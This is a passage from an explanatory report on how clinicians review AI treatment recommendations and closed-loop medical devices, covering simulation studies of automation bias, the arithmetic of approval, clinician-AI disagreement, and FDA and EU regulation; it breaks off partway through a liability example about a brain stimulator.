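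A related risk is that software could learn from incorrect instructions that staff followed. In the Salt Lake City records, staff followed 82 of the 300 incorrect instructions in the 12-patient group. Henderson and colleagues argue that this wasn't blind obedience, since the steps were small and an instruction could depart from the protocol and still suit the patient. That may be true, but if developers had used every followed instruction as an example of good practice, they would have included those 82. Many incorrect instructions came from late or mistaken data entry, so the software could have learned from those errors.

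Developers can limit the problem by recording whether the clinician had seen the software's proposal before giving each answer. They can give more weight to judgements made before the clinician saw the proposal, and treat one-click acceptance as weak evidence. They should also keep a set of test cases that clinicians have judged without seeing software output, as the two therapists did for Lee and colleagues. If the software's agreement with its users keeps rising while its score on those test cases stays the same or falls, the users are probably adapting to the software.

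These test cases still measure only whether the software matches clinicians. The team would have had to follow the first call to stop some of the time to find out whether resting then would have helped the Toronto patient. In exercise that both the therapist and the patient consider safe, software could occasionally choose at random between resting now and resting five reaches later, then log how the patient performs. Choosing at random wouldn't be acceptable for a large insulin dose that a nurse has just refused.

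## What clinician review catches and misses

A nurse who refuses an insulin dose may be preventing an overdose or withholding treatment the patient needs. Requiring approval makes treatment safer only if clinicians stop enough bad proposals to make up for the good ones they block or delay.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose an advisory system makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones stops 30 and approves the other 20. If she also rejects 4 per cent of the 950 sound proposals, she blocks 38 changes that would have helped.

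Now suppose a device makes the changes itself, within limits that stop 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Thirty wrong changes take effect, ten more than with the reviewer. If the limits don't block any sound changes (narrow limits would block some), using the reviewer prevents those ten errors but loses 38 sound changes. Review is worth that loss if a wrong change does, on average, more than 3.8 times as much harm as blocking a sound one. An insulin overdose probably does that much harm, but setting the resistance on a reaching robot one step too high may not.

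Clinician approval becomes harder to justify as the software improves. If only ten proposals in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer stops six of them and the limits stop four. The reviewer therefore prevents two more errors than the limits do, but patients lose about 40 good changes that the reviewer blocks.

Suppose a device has both limits and a reviewer, and the limits stop 20 of 50 errors. If the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the other 30, only 12 reach patients. This estimate is optimistic because the extreme doses that limits stop are also the easiest for a person to spot. If a reviewer working without limits would catch 30 of the 50 errors, including all 20 that the limits stop, she would catch only 10 of the other 30. The remaining 20 would reach patients with or without the limits.

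These counts give a tenfold insulin overdose the same weight as a 5 per cent overdose, but a reviewer who misses 20 small errors may protect patients better than one who misses a single huge one. They also leave out delay, so a sound proposal that waits two hours for approval counts as a success even if the patient's oxygen was low the whole time.

The harm from an error also depends on how long it lasts. A closed-loop spinal cord stimulator can correct a bad pulse with the next one, but a basal rate that is too high can stay in a patient's pump for three weeks.

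Finally, a reviewer can judge only what appears on the screen. If the software fails to propose a needed increase in oxygen, the reviewer has nothing to reject, so an approval step does not protect against that form of automation bias.

### Testing doctors with unsafe doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues estimated how often doctors would stop a dangerous dose. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients in a mock ward at Imperial College London, with a mannequin to examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often treat sepsis with fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, but nobody knows the best dose of either for an individual patient.

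For each patient, the doctor chose doses for the coming hour, saw a recommendation from a fictitious AI system, and chose again. The researchers wrote the recommendations, and each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, so that the doctors would start with some trust in the system. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

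The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe doses and 29 per cent of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe doses, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues assume the senior doctor would most likely have rejected the dose. That is reasonable, but doctors wanted a second opinion in 40 per cent of cases before they had seen any recommendation, so some of these requests probably weren't prompted by noticing an error. The 29 per cent for safe doses excludes such requests, so it is fairer to compare it with the 83 per cent for unsafe doses, which excludes them too.

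In the invented example, a reviewer with those rates would let through eight or nine of the 50 wrong proposals and block about 275 of the 950 sound ones. But a doctor who stopped a "safe" dose was not necessarily mistaken. The doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely, so a dose the researchers considered safe could be far from what a particular doctor thought best.

Doctors might catch fewer errors on a real ward. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses could inflate the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. The doctors were also under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in live use. One in three recommendations was unsafe, and a doctor who sees only one unsafe recommendation in a hundred may stop looking for them.

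Colleagues can also weaken a review. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor to accept the AI's recommendation. Two of 38 doctors, both junior, reversed their correct refusals and let the unsafe dose go ahead. Two is too few to estimate how often this happens.

Junior doctors wanted a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for senior doctors. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors should perhaps use some tools only when they can reach a senior colleague.

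### A rejected dose can still change the prescription

After seeing the recommendation, the doctors changed their own prescription in 105 of 228 cases. They changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation and 0.01 after a safe one. The unsafe doses were further from the doctors' initial choices, so the doctors had further to move.

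Festor and colleagues measured a recommendation's influence by dividing the change in the doctor's dose by the distance between her first dose and the recommendation. If a doctor first chooses 0.1, the software recommends 0.5, and she settles on 0.2, she has moved a quarter of the way. If she also says she would stop the recommended dose, a decision log would record a rejection, even though she has doubled her prescription. By this measure, unsafe recommendations influenced doctors about as much as safe ones. The doctors they influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which is reassuring if someone is available to give one.

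All the doctors committed to a dose before they saw the advice, so committing first doesn't remove the advice's influence. It may reduce that influence, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group that saw the advice first. In a 2021 experiment on choosing food, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on wrong suggestions when the design made them think for themselves, for example by having them answer before they saw the suggestion. The effect may not be as large for doctors choosing a dose. Recording the first answer is still useful, because without it nobody would know that the doctor in the example had doubled her dose.

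An earlier experiment, reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), did include cases without advice. In it, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer, taking about 80 seconds per case. For each case, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation.

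Compared with no advice, doctors' fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when they saw the AI recommendation and 70 when they saw other doctors' doses. Only the shift with AI was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that doctors trust AI more than their colleagues, because the two shifts were similar in size and the AI's doses differed from the other doctors' doses. The cases had no agreed right answer, so the experiment measured how much the advice changed doses but not whether those changes were errors.

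Doctors' experience and attitude to AI made little difference to how closely they followed the advice, so a hospital can't assume that senior or sceptical doctors will be less influenced by it.

### Explanations did little to help

Explanations might help a reviewer catch errors by showing why the software proposed a dose. In the 2023 experiment, the explanation listed the patient data that most influenced the recommendation. Fluid doses shifted by 85 millilitres an hour with the explanation and 90 without it. Some doctors said the listed factors made no physiological sense.

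The simulated ward offered four explanations at once:

- how the dose was expected to change the patient's risk of death
- how much better it scored than the alternatives
- which five measurements had counted most
- which three past cases had most influenced the software

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses to find out whether doctors used the AI's explanations. The 19 doctors with usable recordings looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommended dose was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommended dose. The doctors looked at each explanation an average of 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

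The doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after an unsafe recommendation. That may be sensible when the dose is absurd, because the number alone is enough to reject it. But if the dose looks plausible and the fault is a mistyped blood pressure, the doctor would have to check the chart or the patient to find it. Neither experiment tested this kind of error.

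The 19 doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of the four types did not match how much they looked at each. A satisfaction survey is therefore weak evidence that explanations make review safer.

Software could also show clinicians what information it lacks. *Computer Says*, by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, suggests that medical AI could warn clinicians when patient data are missing, or when a decision also depends on what only the patient can report. Insulin pump software could state beside each proposal that it doesn't account for steroids or recent illness, which would prompt the clinician to ask about them. The idea is plausible but needs testing, and the paper warns that too much caution can mislead clinicians when the evidence is strong.

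### Findings from diagnosis may not transfer

Some of the most worrying results on automation bias come from diagnosis. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice on a dermatology problem. In a radiology study they also cite, specialists rejected poor advice much more often than non-specialists did, but some still followed it. In a third study, which is closer to treatment, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations by a tool for choosing psychiatric medication.

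Treatment recommendations from software may be easier to review than image diagnoses in some ways and harder in others. A doctor at the bedside can examine the patient and knows the usual range of doses, while someone reading a scan often has little to go on beyond the image the software analysed. That may be one reason the intensive care doctors did so much better than the general practitioners. But a doctor who approves a slightly wrong dose for sepsis may never find out, whereas a biopsy can show whether a suspicious mole was cancer.

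The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill after regularly using AI also comes from images. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced the software and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

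The finding may not transfer to ventilators, because spotting a growth on a video is a different skill from setting a ventilator. But a ventilator that stays in automatic mode nearly all the time, as in the ACTiVE trial, gives staff little practice at choosing settings. If the sensor then fails because the patient is in shock, an out-of-practice nurse has to choose the settings for one of the most difficult patients on the unit.

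Some critics treat loss of skill as a reason to abandon clinician review. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a 2026 *JAMA* article co-written by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. The article argues that AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI, and that the technology will improve while physicians' skills decline. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians, concludes more modestly that anyone assessing an AI tool should consider whether it will work alone or with a clinician's review.

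For devices that adjust treatment, the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim. The large ventilation trial found that automatic control did not significantly increase ventilator-free days, and doctors in the simulated ward would have stopped most of the dangerous doses. But the critics are right that a reviewer can make good software's results worse, as the reviewer in the invented example does for 38 of 1,000 proposals.

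### What acceptance rates can hide

Clinicians reject some kinds of computer advice far more often than others. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts, the warnings that appear when a prescription may be dangerous. Nurses in the two-hospital study of insulin advice overruled less than 2 per cent of recommendations.

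Neither kind of figure measures how well anyone reviewed the advice. In the table, four hypothetical reviewers each assess the same 1,000 proposals, 50 of which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Proposals accepted | Wrong ones stopped | Sound ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every error | 95% | 50 | 0 |
| Rejects one in 20 at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
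| Rejects nine in ten at random | 10% | 45 | 855 |

If one in 20 recommendations is wrong, a reviewer who rejects only the wrong ones has the same acceptance rate as one who rejects one in 20 at random, but the random reviewer is almost useless. A very low acceptance rate could mean that the software is poor, or that staff have seen so many pointless warnings that they dismiss even important ones by reflex.

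A hospital could tell these situations apart by testing its staff on simulated patients, using proposals that experts have already judged. It should count both the bad proposals that staff accept and the good ones they reject. How long staff take to decide is also useful evidence. If a nurse approves a change of ventilator settings two seconds after it appears, she probably hasn't checked the patient.

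### When the clinician and the software disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, use an invented case to examine how a disagreement should end. A 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung, along with kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. Software that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without drugs, and clinical guidelines don't settle the matter.

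#### The clinician prevails

One rule is that the clinician's view should prevail. It suits this case because Dr Parker has information that the software lacks. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. The same reasoning applies to the pump user who has just stopped taking steroids.

The rule is harder to defend when the clinician has no extra information and simply prefers a familiar setting. Pozzi and colleagues also point out that a clinician who dismisses the software's recommendation may miss a useful chance to reconsider. Dr Parker, for example, might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the software had first proposed.

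Some argue that clinicians should defer to the software because it can draw on more evidence than any one of them. Pozzi and colleagues reply that performing well on average doesn't make the software an authority on a particular patient, whose fears and priorities also matter.

#### A second opinion

The philosophers Kempt and Nagel proposed in 2022 that when software contradicts a physician's diagnosis, another physician should give an opinion. In a reply, *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand objected to treating agreement and disagreement so differently, since a physician and the software can agree and both be wrong.

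In the invented example, the reviewer rejects 68 proposals, 30 wrong and 38 sound, and each would go to a second clinician. The second clinician could approve many of the 38 sound proposals, but would never see the 20 wrong ones that the first reviewer accepted. A second opinion therefore corrects excessive caution much better than it corrects missed errors. It could also take a lot of senior staff time. At the rates from the simulated ward, more than 300 of every 1,000 proposals would need a second opinion.

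Pozzi and colleagues add that the patient with the clot may not be able to wait, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. Waiting a day for a colleague's view on brain stimulator settings usually does little harm, but even an hour may be too long for a patient on a ventilator.

#### The safer option

Choosing the safer option would not settle the disagreement in Pozzi and colleagues' case because, as they show, both sides are already being cautious. The software's recommendation guards against another clot, and Dr Parker's guards against bleeding. Insulin presents the same difficulty, because a lower dose reduces the risk of low glucose but raises the risk of high glucose and, if the patient gets far too little, ketoacidosis.

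The rule of taking the lower of the clinician's and the software's figures works better when one mistake is clearly worse than the other. In a single session on a reaching robot, choosing the lower resistance at worst makes that session too easy. Over many sessions, though, the rule produces too little treatment. Suppose the right dose is 10 units, and the clinician and the software each choose 9 or 11 with equal probability, independently of each other. Taking the lower figure gives 9 units three times out of four, so the average is 9.5. That is 5 per cent too little, although neither the clinician nor the software is biased.

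#### Finding the source of the disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to first ask whether a disagreement comes from different evidence, different views of the risks or different values, rather than follow one procedure for every disagreement. Depending on the answer, a clinician might repeat a test, gather more information, change the dose or talk to the patient about what matters most.

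This is good advice for a doctor with time to think, but a device such as a ventilator has to deliver some setting while people work out why they disagree, so someone must choose a default in advance. Compromise doesn't always work either. If a patient with a small clot needs either full treatment or none, a short course could add some risk of bleeding without enough protection.

A hospital could agree on a default for each setting and also consider why the clinician and the software disagree. If the clinician has information that the software lacks, her decision should stand. If the disagreement depends on a doubtful measurement, someone should repeat it, and the device should keep the old setting while the patient is stable. If the clinician's goal differs from the one the software is designed to meet, the decision should follow the patient's own priorities where possible.

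### What a reviewer needs

The doctors with eye-tracking data spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each simulated patient. At that pace, reviewing every change by a single automatic ventilator would be a full-time job, though a nurse who already knows the patient would be faster. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that review requires clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention to also catch the errors of complex software, and that patients can't rely on this as a failsafe.

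The reviewer also needs information that the software doesn't have, such as a blood sample to check a doubtful pulse oximeter reading. A clinician who reviews a proposal from home with only the software's data can check whether the dose is reasonable for those data, but not whether the data are right.

A reviewer has to be able to recognize a reasonable setting, and keeping that skill takes practice. Hospitals could have staff regularly set devices by hand, either on suitable patients or in simulation. Clinicians would also get practice when they occasionally record their own choice before seeing a proposal.

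Finally, the clinician needs the authority to refuse. Toro-Tobon describes a doctor who believes that a lump in the thyroid is harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the result, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be blamed if the tool was right. The example comes from image reading, but a treatment device can also make refusing harder than accepting. If a nurse can accept a dose with one click but has to write a paragraph and find a doctor to refuse it, she will probably accept some doses that she doubts. Refusing should be as quick as accepting, and a junior clinician who refuses should be able to reach a senior one at any hour.

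## What regulators require

In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from device regulation if the clinicians can check the reasoning behind its advice. The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Both treat a product that adjusts treatment by itself as a medical device, but neither requires a clinician to approve every change.

### The American exemption for advisory software

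The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some software from the legal definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but the four conditions come from the Act itself, and software has to meet all of them:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals or patterns from sensor systems.
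- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who the software is for, which inputs it uses and how they tested it, to make independent review possible. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. For example, a program that ranks cancer drugs can be exempt if it provides the full studies behind the ranking and identifies which of them best match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments without providing this information is a device.

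This condition requires only that a professional be able to check the advice, even if she would miss an error in practice. In the simulated intensive care ward, doctors did not look significantly more at the software's explanations when the recommended dose was dangerous. The FDA says some developers may need to test how people use their software. But at the agency's town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (March 2026), an official said it had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would demonstrate independent review. A developer could therefore meet the condition with good documentation that few clinicians read.

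Most of the advisory systems described so far would not qualify for the exemption anyway, because of the data they use. The FDA counts readings from a continuous glucose sensor as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device even if a clinician approves every change to the pump. Beacon analyses continuous measurements of air flow and pressure, and StimFit analyses brain scans, so neither would be exempt.

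Whether software is exempt also depends on how often someone takes the measurement. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluid can be exempt, but software that analyses hourly pulse oximeter readings to warn of deterioration cannot. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling, and a few finger-prick glucose readings a day fall somewhere along it.

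### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. The four conditions stayed the same, but the agency changed how it applies them to single recommendations and urgent decisions.

According to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023), the FDA suggested in the previous version of its guidance, from 2022, that exempt software offer a prioritised list of options instead of one specific answer. It did so because it was concerned that professionals would rely too heavily on automated suggestions, particularly in urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the agency had added conditions that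 the statute did not support.

Under the revised guidance, software that recommends one specific treatment still falls outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. One of its examples is software that recommends an antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The software is still legally a device, so this policy gives its maker less security than the exemption would.

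The guidance does not set out how a developer should show that only one option is appropriate. Showing this would be difficult for most insulin doses, since physicians often choose different doses for the same patient.

The FDA also no longer treats urgency as a separate reason why software isn't "supporting" a professional, but it still considers urgency when deciding whether the professional can review the advice independently. Software for urgent decisions remains outside the exemption because professionals are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The new policy on single recommendations doesn't cover this software either, since it applies only to software that meets all the other conditions.

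For example, the policy can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. At the town hall, the FDA official added that some warnings about the next 24 hours might still leave enough time for review. Software used in intensive care is not automatically a device either.

Stricter treatment of urgent advice makes sense, since a clinician with only seconds to decide can check little. The agency's revision process is easier to criticise. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size.

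### What the FDA expects of closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers closed-loop devices, such as ventilators that set their own oxygen level and automated insulin pumps. Parts of it also apply to implanted stimulators, but it doesn't address the further issues raised by their long-term use. Like the guidance on advice, it contains recommendations, and manufacturers can justify a different approach.

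The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare the device with current care. If clinicians normally examine the whole patient before changing a treatment but the device relies on one measurement, the manufacturer should identify that difference and consider its risks. If a trial tested a set of rules by having staff adjust an infusion once an hour, and a device applies the same rules every few minutes, the manufacturer also has to consider whether the faster changes affect safety, because the trial did not test them.

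The FDA suggests considering limits on how fast the dose can change and on the total delivered over time, as well as on the size of each dose. The total should include any treatment that the body hasn't yet responded to, such as insulin from a pump that is still working under the skin. If the pump didn't count this insulin, a series of doses that each seem safe could add up to an overdose.

The device should detect unsafe conditions and switch to a fallback mode. If that mode depends on a person's response, the manufacturer should allow enough time for them to react. For example, if a ventilator gives a nurse ten seconds' warning before handing over control, someone needs to be at the bedside.

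Automatic control can also hide a patient's deterioration. If a ventilator keeps raising the oxygen, the patient's blood oxygen may stay normal while the lungs get worse, so the low-oxygen alarm never sounds. The FDA recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and has given, and warn the user when it approaches its limits. It also recommends logging mode changes, automatic adjustments and clinicians' interventions so that investigators can trace the cause of a failure.

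Because a trial can't include every combination of patient and fault, manufacturers can test the control software on simulated patients. They can also connect the real device to a simulation to see how its sensors and pumps behave. The FDA recommends checking the simulation against data that wasn't used to build it. The agency also generally expects manufacturers to test the controller on a different simulation from the one they used to design it. Otherwise, a wrong assumption about how patients respond could affect both the design and the test.

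Manufacturers should also test how people use the device. If the instructions rely on the user to notice danger and step in, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. This recommendation is more demanding than the independent-review condition for exempt advice, which a developer can usually meet by supplying the right information. During training, users may need to experience automation failures and their own complacency to learn to recognise both.

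### IEC 60601-1-10

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 sets out requirements for developing these controllers. It is voluntary in the United States, but the FDA recommends that manufacturers follow it or an equivalent method, and refers to it for most of the technical detail. The standard covers the hazards to consider, how to specify the controller's response, which disturbances to analyse, and what the device should do after a fault. It also covers usability, alarms, logging and instructions for users.

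The response specifications describe how the device moves a patient towards the set point. Suppose a ventilator has a blood oxygen set point of 94 per cent and the patient's reading is 88. The ventilator delivers more oxygen, and the reading climbs to 97 before settling at 95 after four minutes. The overshoot is 3 percentage points, the settling time is four minutes, and the remaining error is 1 point. A manufacturer should state what the device is designed to achieve, then show that it achieves this in different patients and during disturbances such as movement or a change in other treatment.

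These figures measure how well the device controls the measured variable, not whether patients benefit. That distinction mattered in the ACTiVE trial of automatic ventilation. The FDA guidance doesn't prescribe a clinical trial for every closed-loop device, because the devices' uses and risks vary so much. It encourages manufacturers to discuss the design of any trial with the agency.

### Updating an algorithm and adapting to a patient

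A manufacturer that changes the software in an authorised device may have to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. The manufacturer can then release changes that follow the plan without a new application.

The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe the intended changes, set out how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of an insulin pump might plan to retrain its glucose prediction model every year on new records. The plan could require each new version to predict low glucose at least as well as the old one in both children and adults. If a new version did better in adults but worse in children, the maker could not release it under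 the plan.

This kind of update is different from a device adapting to one patient. The iLet adapts its insulin doses to its user, but it can do so by following the same rules throughout. Two pumps with identical software should calculate the same next dose from the same patient's complete history, but an update could change that dose. The FDA assesses adaptation under fixed rules when it authorises the device, so the manufacturer doesn't need a change control plan for it.

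The distinction is less clear when a device retrains its own model on a patient's data. The FDA's guidance allows a plan to cover both updates to every device and changes that differ between hospitals or patients. The manufacturer then has to set limits for versions that do not exist yet and specify how the device will test each one before using it.

Changes made under a plan should keep the product within its intended use, so a company that wanted its dose adviser to start controlling a pump would almost certainly need a new authorisation.

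### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, whether or not a clinician can review its reasoning. The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with class III the highest risk. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

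A treatment device is in class III if it also measures the patient and uses the result to determine much of the treatment. The regulation gives closed-loop systems as an example. Before a device in any class above I can be sold, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product or the manufacturer's quality system.

The AI Act classes AI as "high-risk" and adds duties for it if the AI is a medical device, or part of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. A brain stimulator with two fixed thresholds might therefore fall outside the Act, while an advisory program that learned from patient data would fall within it, even though only the stimulator acts by itself. The Medical Device Regulation applies to both.

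#### Oversight, logs and users' duties

Article 14 requires providers, usually the manufacturers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures should suit the system's risks and degree of autonomy.

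A clinician could provide this oversight by approving each proposal or by setting limits and monitoring an automatic device. She also needs a way to tell when to stop the device, because a stop button is of little use without one.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system performs after sale. For medical devices, the article doesn't list the fields to record, so a log could comply without recording why a clinician rejected a dose.

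Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations or professionals that use a system under their own authority. A hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the system appears to present a serious risk, the hospital must suspend it and tell the provider. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are suitable for the system's purpose.

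The requirement for authority and support is useful because a nurse trained to oversee the software may still lack the authority to refuse a dose.

The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so manufacturers don't need a separate approval for them, and they can combine the documentation. The AI Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, it doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original one.

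#### The date for medical devices

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in its Annex I, including the Medical Device Regulation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to an independent guide of the same name, the amendments delayed the date for these products by 12 months, which makes it 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in medical devices.

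The earlier date, 2 December 2027, applies to a separate list of uses in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

A pending reform of device law could change this again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act's annex where most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. EU device law would then set the AI requirements for these devices. The rapporteur in the European Parliament's health committee responded on 1 July 2026 with a draft report with over 130 amendments, according to BioSlice Blog's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?*.

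The committee has since adopted a position. caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members want to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI medical devices. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Some updates would no longer trigger a full reassessment.

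The 2 August 2028 date still applies because a committee position is not law. If the reform takes effect before then, Articles 12, 14 and 26 might never apply directly to medical devices. The reform could also change how software is classified, but Parliament's draft would probably not let much more software into class I, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

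### One insulin calculator under both systems

Suppose a company develops software that learns from a patient's continuous glucose readings, meals and past doses, then calculates how much insulin the patient needs. The company could sell it to clinicians as a tool that recommends doses, or use it to control a pump.

#### As advice to a clinician

In the United States, the adviser is a device because it analyses continuous glucose readings. The clinician's approval doesn't change that, and neither does a good explanation of each dose. Like Advisor Pro and Smart Basal, the adviser would probably be an insulin therapy adjustment device, which is in class II of the FDA's three classes. (Class III is the highest risk, whereas for recalls Class I is the most serious.)

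To try to qualify for the exemption, the company could limit the product to occasional laboratory results and have it suggest several starting doses from a published guideline, showing the clinician how the patient fits each one. This version might meet all four conditions if the decision could wait for a routine appointment. But it could no longer detect that the patient's glucose falls at 3 a.m., so its advice could be worse than that of the regulated version.

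The software could also use a simple formula. If a patient plans to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and one unit of insulin covers 10 grams, the meal needs 6 units. Lowering glucose from 180 to 120 mg/dl takes another 2 units if each unit lowers it by 30. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* describes an FDA policy of not enforcing device requirements for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, partly because people can do them by hand. The policy wouldn't cover software that learns from the patient's data. The FDA also treats a mealtime calculator as a device when it advises the patient, because the patient is not a health professional and the decision is urgent.

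In the EU, the adviser would be at least class IIa, and more likely class IIb or III, because a large insulin overdose can kill. The software learns from data, so the AI Act's high-risk duties would also apply from August 2028. The clinic would have to assign someone suitable to oversee the software, and the company would have to design it so that this person could spot and reject a bad dose.

#### As automatic control of a pump

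If the company connects the software to a pump, the dose of 8 units can reach the patient before a clinician sees it. The company then has to show what happens when the sensor fails, how the software accounts for insulin still active in the body, and how the patient learns that automatic control has stopped. A trial in which clinicians reviewed the doses every three weeks would not be enough to show that the software can safely adjust them every five minutes.

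| | Advice to a clinician | Automatic control of a pump |
|---|---|---|
| US status | Device, usually class II | Device, class II or III depending on the design |
| EU device class | At least IIa, probably IIb or III | III |
| AI Act duties | From 2 August 2028 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Who applies each dose? | Clinician or patient, after the clinician approves it | Pump |

The FDA has a class II category for controllers that work with separately authorised pumps and glucose sensors, but it has put some complete automated systems in class III. Changing a device from giving advice to automatic control therefore doesn't always raise its FDA class, though it does change what the company has to test. The EU's closed-loop rule puts the automatic version in class III.

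Oversight under the AI Act is harder to arrange when the patient takes the pump home. Under the Act, someone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so the patient has none of a hospital's duties under Article 26. The clinic that prescribed the pump might be a deployer, but its staff aren't watching the pump overnight. The manufacturer therefore has to design the alarms, limits and stop control for a patient who may be asleep.

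## Who is responsible when treatment causes harm

Regulators decide whether a device can go on sale. If it later injures a patient, a court may have to decide who pays, and the answer depends partly on whether a person or the device made the last change.

Take an invented case. A 68-year-old man with Parkinson's disease has a brain stimulator. One morning it delivers 3.2 milliamps, although 2.6 would have controlled his symptoms. The extra current causes dyskinesia, and he falls in his kitchen and breaks a hip. There are four ways he could have come to receive 3.2 milliamps:

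- Software proposed raising the current from 2.6 to 3.2, and his clinician accepted.
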